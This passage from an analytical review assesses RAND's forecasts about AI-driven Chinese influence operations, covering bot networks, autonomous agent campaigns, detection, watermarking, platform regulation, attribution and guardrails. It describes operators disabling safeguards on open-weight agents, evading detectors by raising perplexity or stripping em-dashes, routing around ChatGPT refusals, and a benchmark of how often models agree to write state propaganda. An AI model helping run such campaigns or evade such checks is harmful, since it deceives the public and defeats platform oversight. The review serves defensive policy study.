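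A network of that size doesn't require generative AI either. Zhang (2026), in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, notes that Twitter (now X) suspended about 200,000 spam accounts around a Chinese operation against the Hong Kong protests in August 2019. In January 2026, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the Chinese government had a pool of five to ten million accounts, registered before X tightened its sign-up rules. He said it used them to bury search results under pornography during political unrest. If that figure is roughly right, China has plenty of accounts, though it may still lack ones that people would want to follow.

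For *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, the US government contractor Two Six Technologies trained machine-learning models to find fake pro-China and pro-Russia accounts on X and compared their activity in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The accounts' posting fell by half. Between 5,000 and 11,000 accounts were active for each country, with no major increase. Among the pro-China accounts, the share of original posts with images doubled, and the accounts used more English and posted at a slower, more human pace.

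This contradicts the prediction that astroturfing with bots would "increase dramatically", at least among the accounts visible to the study. It fits the paper's emphasis on believable messengers better, since the operators seem to have concentrated on looking human. So far, a typical account has received only one engagement, such as a like, share or reply, for every 3 to 50 posts. About 15 accounts a year did much better, with tens of thousands of followers each, but all were pro-Russian.

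Musser's prices help explain why an operator might continue anyway. One engagement costs between $1.32 and $22 with human-written posts at 44 cents each. It costs between 3 and 50 cents with AI-written posts at one cent each, excluding the cost of the accounts. That is cheap if engagement is worth having, though some of it comes from other fake accounts.

The study has limits relevant to RAND's forecast. Two Six Technologies sells this sort of analysis and shares its full method only on request. Its models had an average precision of 86% and an average recall of 83%, so roughly one in seven flagged accounts was a false alarm, and the models missed about one in six of the accounts they were meant to find. They were not designed to find deep-cover accounts, which discuss another country's politics without ever mentioning China or Russia. The study would therefore exclude an account that only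 complained about American electricity bills, and it would exclude the online friend RAND describes until that account mentioned Taiwan.

### Agents that run the whole campaign

The paper's boldest technical claim was that whole campaigns would run autonomously. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), published in The New York Times in September, reported that this had happened. Operators had used Chinese open-weight models to build AI agents, which can operate software and carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok, filled them with posts and coordinated the messages. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally prevent this.

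The article relies on unnamed US officials and security researchers, who called the campaigns crude. It covers three countries, and it says much less about China than the headline suggests:

| | China | Iran | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | A state-backed group, not named | A state-backed group | Two private companies, one of them IntelEye |
| Target | Not reported | Americans | Debate before Israel's elections (IntelEye) |
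| Fake accounts | Number not reported | Posed as ordinary people in big US cities | About 1,000 working (IntelEye's figure) |
| Reach | Not reported | Nearly 80,000 followers | Little success (IntelEye's account) |

The Iranian case is probably one that Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had described a month earlier. In both descriptions, fake Americans in big cities tagged journalists and politicians, posted memes and attacked Republicans. The network Meta described had about 79,400 followers but only 35 accounts. Meta mentioned AI-generated content but no agents, and said elsewhere in the report that it had not yet seen threat actors use agents "extensively at scale". The officials may know things that Meta doesn't, since the campaigns ran on several platforms, but the network Meta described was far too small to be a swarm.

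IntelEye's experience is more informative about delivery. The company told The New York Times that it had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but that only about 1,000 worked, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of the Times report. Officials had said the agents created the accounts themselves. IntelEye also said that it was doing defensive research and did not run influence campaigns.

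A simulation by researchers at the University of Southern California and their colleagues suggests that coordination is the easier part. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, presented in 2026, Orlando and colleagues put LLM agents with a shared propaganda goal on an artificial social network, where other agents played ordinary users. The propagandists knew only the goal in one version, also knew who their teammates were in a second, and discussed strategy and voted on it in a third. They amplified one another almost as much when they only knew their teammates as when they held votes. Li Bicheng's plan for several agents to work on the same aim therefore looks feasible with quite simple instructions. But the simulation did not test whether people would be taken in, because the ordinary users were also language models, and no platform was trying to delete the accounts.

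In the public record, end-to-end automation first appears about three years after the paper, not within months. The only public evidence of it in Chinese operations is a few sentences from anonymous officials.

### Would a fake crowd persuade anyone?

Language models can persuade people who talk to them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults. They used 19 models to argue for positions on 707 political issues and measured how far participants then agreed. A conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%. The most persuasive models produced the most factual claims and tended to be less accurate.

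The experiment's participants had agreed to spend several minutes on a political discussion, whereas most social media users never see a given fake account or scroll straight past it. The result therefore does not prove that AI astroturfing works. If a conversation moves someone ten points on a 100-point scale, but only one voter in a thousand has one, the average voter moves by a hundredth of a point.

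The chatbots also worked differently, by persuading people with arguments, whereas a fake crowd is supposed to work by making an opinion look common. To test the crowd effect, researchers would have to show participants many fake accounts that seem independent, mixed in with real ones, some of which argue back, and check participants' views weeks later. Conversations persuaded people more than single messages did, so the finding gives the least reason to expect short comments to work, and those are mostly what Chinese operators have been caught posting.

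In a Russian case, a user linked to the Rybar network had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views. Another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. The same model wrote both tweets from the same prompt, so the gap in views was probably due to the number of followers.

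For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp and colleagues interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan, as well as people who make and counter propaganda in India. The Taiwanese interviewees saw outright deception as only part of the problem and worried more about efforts to distort how common certain narratives appear online. Their concern is close to RAND's fear that a few thousand accounts could make a doubt look like common sense. The study found that AI helped mainly with efficiency, such as moving material between languages and formats, and with avoiding detection. The interviews show what experienced defenders believe is happening, but they don't measure whether Taiwanese voters changed their minds.

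Likes and shares can also be the wrong measure. In *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, OpenAI argues that counting them misses the point of China's operations, which combine online abuse with offline coercion. This is a fair argument about the police campaigns, which succeed when a dissident stops posting, even if nobody shares the campaign's posts. The ChatGPT user claimed that some dissidents had stopped. The argument is much weaker for a campaign to change American opinion about data centres, because Americans have to see it for it to work.

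### Operations nobody has found

The operations described above were all detected, and the most effective ones may not have been. An AI company can watch an operation take shape on its models but, as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges, can no longer see it once it goes live. None of the nine influence operations in that report came from China, but this is weak evidence of Chinese inactivity because operators can run DeepSeek or Qwen locally instead of using Anthropic's models. Platforms see the accounts but usually not the model behind them, and they find networks largely through signs of coordination. Both AI companies and platforms would therefore have difficulty detecting a persona developed slowly that never mentions China and rarely interacts with other accounts in its network.

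The low engagement figures describe only the operations that investigators found, which are probably worse than average, though it is impossible to say by how much. A few hundred careful personas could plausibly be at work unnoticed. A network of millions pushing the same view on Taiwan would be harder to hide, because its accounts would have to act together at some point and would leave behavioural and technical traces. Meta says it found this year's networks through such traces, even though all of them used generative AI.

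## The paper's policy options and what became of them

Marcellino and colleagues close with more than a dozen possible defences, grouped as technical, policy and diplomatic. They assume that generative AI will be "ubiquitous and unregulated globally", so a defence can't depend on controlling the models a foreign government uses. They say none of the options is an easy choice. Many set free speech against security, or a platform's profits against its integrity, and the authors wanted a public debate about them before the 2024 elections.

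By late 2026 the European Union had acted on platform transparency, and companies were removing fake accounts. In the United States, most options that needed federal action had stalled, and several offices that might have carried them out had closed.

### Detecting and labelling AI text

The simplest detectors measure perplexity, which is how surprising a language model finds a piece of text. The model works out what probability it would have given each word, and then

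perplexity = 1 ÷ geometric mean of the word probabilities.

Text whose words have a typical probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. AI text tends to score low because models mostly generate likely words. But people also write predictable things, such as birthday wishes, and a short post has few words to average over. An operator can also ask a model for less predictable text. Marcellino and colleagues give the example of asking for a perplexity of about 600.

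Operators already remove other signs of AI. In a Russian operation that OpenAI described in February 2026, a user told ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes, which many readers associate with chatbots. ChatGPT still used them in one article, and someone garbled the text by removing them before publication.

Detectors trained on realistic examples do better. For *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues had two open-weight models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users. The models received a short profile of each user, sometimes with examples of past conversations, and replied to messages the user had also answered. The researchers trained detectors on the resulting pairs of real and fake replies, then tested them on posts by real AI-powered Twitter bots. In the table, a detector that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always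 ranks the AI as more suspicious than the human scores 1.

| Detector | Judging one post | Judging an account |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, with no special training | 0.54 to 0.59 | 0.67 to 0.81 |
| Language models trained on the imitations | 0.71 to 0.72 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

Accounts are easier to judge than single posts because errors on individual posts partly cancel out. With 20 posts per account, one trained detector already scored about 0.97. This makes the fake online friend in RAND's opening scenario easier to detect, since it has to post a great deal about dogs and camping before bringing up politics.

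The result is probably too optimistic for today's personas, as Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge. The Twitter bots predated the current quality of AI text, and they had been collected only because they revealed themselves as bots. Larger models and more background on the imitated user also made the fakes harder to detect. On imitations made by Trokhymovych's team, the best detector scored at least 0.93 in 16 languages but only 0.73 in Chinese, which is a concern for Taiwan.

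Even a good detector would flag many real people. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's million accounts are AI personas, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of real users. It would flag 900 personas and almost 50,000 real users. Trokhymovych and colleagues say platforms shouldn't use their models for automatic bans.

Watermarking avoids some of this guesswork by marking the text as the model writes it. In a common design, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and nudges the model towards one half. Someone with the key can count the favoured words. About one in 50 human posts of 20 words would contain at least 15 favoured words by chance, but a human text of 200 words would practically never contain 150. Watermarks therefore work better for essays than for tweets. An operator running an open-weight model can also leave them out.

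Marcellino and colleagues also suggested recording the origin of authentic material on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. A photograph would carry a record of its source and edits. This helps against forged pictures but does little about astroturfing, which deceives people about who is speaking. Origin records make more sense for official announcements, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga recommended in 2024 that the US government consider them for its own statements.

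He also wanted platforms to label AI content. The EU's AI Act now requires clear labels, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, but covert operators have a strong incentive to ignore the rule.

### Harder sign-ups and fewer chips

Making accounts harder to open works no matter which model writes the posts, and it fits the paper's suggestion that delivering posts could become the new bottleneck. Sign-up rules can change an operator's costs substantially. According to University of Cambridge figures, text-message verification cost nearly twenty times as much in Japan as in the United States.

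The weakness is that operators can use existing accounts. X has tightened its sign-up rules, but this doesn't affect the millions of older accounts it believes the Chinese government holds. Stricter checks also inconvenience real users, especially those who don't want to hand over a phone number. Operators study the rules too. The internal report on Facebook from the data-centre campaign, which OpenAI described in June 2026, also analysed the site's groups, recommendations, advertising and reporting tools, and recommended keeping the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. Platforms do remove such networks, so this option is in use, but under the companies' own policies.

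Hardware limits are meant to deny a hostile state the chips it needs to train language models. The United States restricted sales of AI chips to China and Russia in 2022. Marcellino and colleagues thought such limits might help, but doubted that the United States could enforce them everywhere or cover every possible opponent, and gave Iran as an example.

A larger problem is that people can download a model instead of training one. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025), small models running on ordinary hardware played eight political personas in 180 Reddit discussions. Four models produced 11,520 replies, and one of the four also scored how well each reply fitted its persona. The persona description affected the replies more than the choice of model did. The experiment shows that small models can stay in character, but no people rated the replies, so it does not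 show whether anyone would believe them.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) provides some evidence on belief. Its 1,054 participants could not reliably tell AI-written news from human writing, even when the model had only seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), small enough to run on a good laptop. Writing news articles is a different task from running a persona, but short posts are hardly more demanding. At 50 tokens a second, a single computer could write a million 40-token posts in a little over nine days.

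Chip limits therefore can't do much to stop AI from writing posts. They could still slow the training of better models and make it more expensive to run thousands of agents around the clock, but they have loosened. In December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Olejnik argues that defenders should focus less on restricting models and more on disrupting campaigns, which seems right for astroturfing.

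### Opening up the platforms

Outside researchers can read public posts, but they usually can't see the login data and other technical traces that link fake accounts. Marcellino and colleagues thought rules on transparency and researcher access could be a powerful tool. The main drawbacks are the loss of privacy for users and the burden on platforms, which would have to hand over sensitive data.

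The EU has gone furthest in regulating platforms. Its Digital Services Act has applied to large platforms since 2023 and requires them to make yearly assessments of risks such as coordinated manipulation and to give vetted researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Act gives researchers a better chance of finding a manipulation network when they look for one.

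The American equivalent is still a bill. Its sponsors published their first draft in 2021. Senators Chris Coons and Bill Cassidy introduced the latest version, U.S. Congress' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), on 1 December 2025, and the Senate sent it to its commerce committee. In September 2026 Jao still described it as proposed. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*, which covers an earlier version, explains that researchers would request data through the National Science Foundation and the Federal Trade Commission would write the privacy and security rules. The bill would also shield researchers from legal liability, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Welcomes the Introduction of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*.

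Taiwan, the paper's main example of a target, has no such law either. Its communications regulator drafted a bill on platforms in 2022, but concerns about free speech kept it from reaching the legislature. Before the late-2026 local elections, prosecutors set up a task force on deepfakes, and the digital ministry planned a network for reporting them. Jao objects that these measures focus on fake content and neglect how accounts work together to distribute it. A deepfake task force could do little about a persona that only shares opinions.

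Marcellino and colleagues also raised a more drastic option: requiring platforms to verify who is behind every account, much as banks do. An operator with 10,000 personas would then need 10,000 identities. Operators could partly get around this with stolen or rented identities, but these cost money and leave traces. Verification would also remove the anonymity that protects people who criticise their government, including the Chinese dissidents whom police operators have been harassing. A leak of the identity records could put those dissidents in danger.

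No US federal law requires such checks, and one would be hard to defend in court because the First Amendment gives broad protection to anonymous political speech. California and several other states have tried the milder step of making automated accounts disclose that they are bots. The Regulatory Review doubts that these laws do much against AI personas that can avoid detection. The laws are also under threat from a task force that the Justice Department set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws. In March, the White House recommended against creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

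### Who exposes foreign campaigns

Public attribution means telling people which government is behind an operation. Marcellino and colleagues expected AI to make this harder and wanted governments to discuss standards of evidence in advance. Standards matter because a convincing fake persona sounds like an ordinary citizen, so a careless accusation could label a real American a Chinese agent. In 2024 Beauchamp-Mustafaga made the idea of public attribution more specific by proposing a yearly public report on foreign influence, written by the intelligence agencies or the State Department's Global Engagement Center.

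Congress let the center's legal authority lapse that December, and the Trump administration then dismantled much of what was left. Official memorandums and announcements from 2025 record these changes:

| Office | Work | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigating covert foreign influence | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it on 5 February |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, election work | Helping election officials with security and false information | The agency paused the work in February for a review |
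| State Department office that replaced the Global Engagement Center | Countering foreign propaganda abroad | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it on 16 April |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Coordinating intelligence on foreign influence | Tulsi Gabbard, director of national intelligence, announced in August that other parts of her office would absorb its core functions |

Rubio said the State Department office had worked to silence and censor Americans. Bondi said disbanding the task force would free up resources and reduce the risk of prosecutors abusing their discretion. The problem behind these complaints is real, since officials looking for foreign personas will inevitably read, and sometimes misjudge, what Americans write. Closing the offices avoids those misjudgements but leaves fewer people looking for the personas.

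Intelligence analysts can still study foreign influence, and the FBI can investigate it even without a dedicated task force. Prosecutors also still have the sanctions and money-laundering laws they have used against foreign bot operations. In July 2024, the Justice Department disrupted a Kremlin-backed bot farm that used AI to create fake American profiles. But Bondi's memorandum also told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. There is no public sign of the yearly report that Beauchamp-Mustafaga proposed.

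Companies have taken over much of the public attribution. OpenAI, Meta and X exposed the main Chinese operations known from 2026. These companies have evidence that outsiders lack, but they also choose what to publish. In October 2025 members of Congress had to write to the platforms to ask how common bots were.

### Teaching people to spot fakes

The paper recommended media literacy for the public and training for the armed forces. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the Defense Department lacked case studies, access to experts and simulated environments for such training. Marcellino and colleagues also wanted the department to play the part of an adversary to test how one might use generative AI. No public record shows that the department started a programme on AI personas in response.

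The paper suggested teaching people to look for signs such as extra fingers in AI-generated pictures. That advice is now outdated, but training can still help people spot some fakes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites an experiment in which three kinds of training all made people better at recognising faces generated by StyleGAN, an older image generator.

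Conversation is harder to judge. In a test described in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a persona, and much less often when it didn't. The judges were trying to find the machine, which few people do while scrolling.

La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, studied something closer to ordinary social media use. They analysed a five-day experiment on a test platform with 80 bots that had learned to avoid detection. The 86 active participants reported accounts they suspected. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, native English speakers scored 0.52 and other participants 0.15. Combining people's reports with software gave the best results. The participants were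 few and three quarters were men, so the exact scores may not carry over to other groups. Still, the study suggests that user reports are worth collecting even when individual users are often wrong.

To counter astroturfing, it may be more useful to teach people that a view's apparent popularity online is weak evidence of what their neighbours think, because people can apply that lesson without spotting any particular fake.

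### Diplomacy

Marcellino and colleagues thought unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts might show whether the two governments could agree to restrain their use of generative AI. China soon offered an opening in October 2023, when it published an AI governance initiative that opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries.

In RAND's *Biden Should Call China's Bluff on Responsible AI* (2023), Beauchamp-Mustafaga called this a lie but wanted President Joe Biden to take it up anyway. He proposed that Biden and Xi Jinping each promise not to use AI to influence the other country's population. He expected China to break the promise, as it had broken an earlier promise not to steal companies' secrets, but thought a public commitment would make it easier to hold Beijing to account. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to begin talks on AI, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga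 observed soon afterwards that the plans seemed to leave out influence operations. No agreement on the subject has become public since.

A declaration of principles would be easier, because Washington could issue one alone. The model was the State Department's February 2023 declaration on the responsible military use of AI. "Social Media Manipulation 3.0" expresses doubt that it would reassure Beijing or Moscow, given how little the governments trust each other. America's own record is another obstacle, since researchers had exposed covert pro-Western accounts that they linked to the US government. In his testimony, Beauchamp-Mustafaga called for an independent review of whether American information campaigns do more good than harm, partly because they may encourage Chinese ones. Neither the declaration nor the review seems to have happened.

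Arms control is the most ambitious option and has made no visible progress either. China and Russia have long said they favour limits on "information weapons". But limits on language models would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count, because a model is a file that anyone can copy and use to write either propaganda or homework. Marcellino and colleagues acknowledged the poor record of arms control in cyberspace and suggested starting with confidence-building measures.

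Cooperation with Taiwan has gone a little further. The paper proposed using the Global Cooperation and Training Framework, through which Taiwan shares expertise with other countries. In July 2026, the framework held a workshop on AI misuse, deepfakes and disinformation with the United States and other partners. The paper also recommended watching Taiwan for early signs of Chinese AI use. Researchers have done some of this, and the content-farm prompt they found is one such sign. The paper's more specific warning sign, a Chinese model trained on Taiwanese forums such as PTT, has not appeared in public.

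### Guardrails on Western models

Marcellino and colleagues gave little weight to guardrails, the rules and training that make a model refuse harmful requests. They correctly wrote that guardrails on ChatGPT would "not have any effect" on how the PLA might use PanGu-Alpha, a Chinese model. But Chinese operators have also used ChatGPT, where guardrails can affect them.

ChatGPT's refusals seem to have had little effect so far. When it refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the operators went ahead without it, and their later status report covered five of the six themes in the original plan. ChatGPT also refused when the contractors behind the data-centre campaign asked for personal attacks on Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", but it still wrote their comments about electricity prices. A model could hardly refuse to write such comments without also refusing ordinary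 Americans.

An operator who meets a refusal can also try another model. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would write social media posts promoting harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 9% of the time, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash 67%, and Ministral 14B 91%. The test used only English and four ways of phrasing the request, so a determined operator could probably get models to comply more often. The results support the RAND paper's premise, because strict guardrails at one company achieve little while capable alternatives are free to download.

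Chinese models have a different restriction. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts for 96% of harmless political statements, but for only 18% of factual statements critical of China. This could make it harder to create a believable Taiwanese persona, though an operator could retrain an open-weight model to remove the restriction, or use an American model. This restriction doesn't explain why the data-centre campaign used ChatGPT, since its comments didn't need to criticise China. OpenAI says it can't determine the reason.

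The paper missed that AI companies can watch how people use their models. None of its options would have them look for influence operations and report them, yet this has produced some of the best evidence about Chinese campaigns. In June 2026 OpenAI described a second group, whose prompts suggested links to China's police. One user called the group's accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. The group asked for cartoons about American tariffs that showed Trump but never Xi, and for posts in traditional characters aimed at Taiwan. OpenAI followed the posts to a wider set of fake accounts on X, some of which falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data.

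Olejnik had argued in 2025 that covert operators would avoid hosted models because the provider could expose them. The Chinese cases show that some operators use them anyway. But each published report gives operators another reason to move to open-weight models, as do stricter refusals. A company that drives an operator away may delay the campaign only briefly and lose sight of it. AI companies already can't see the work of Chinese police teams that reportedly run DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, except when one of those teams uses ChatGPT to edit a report.
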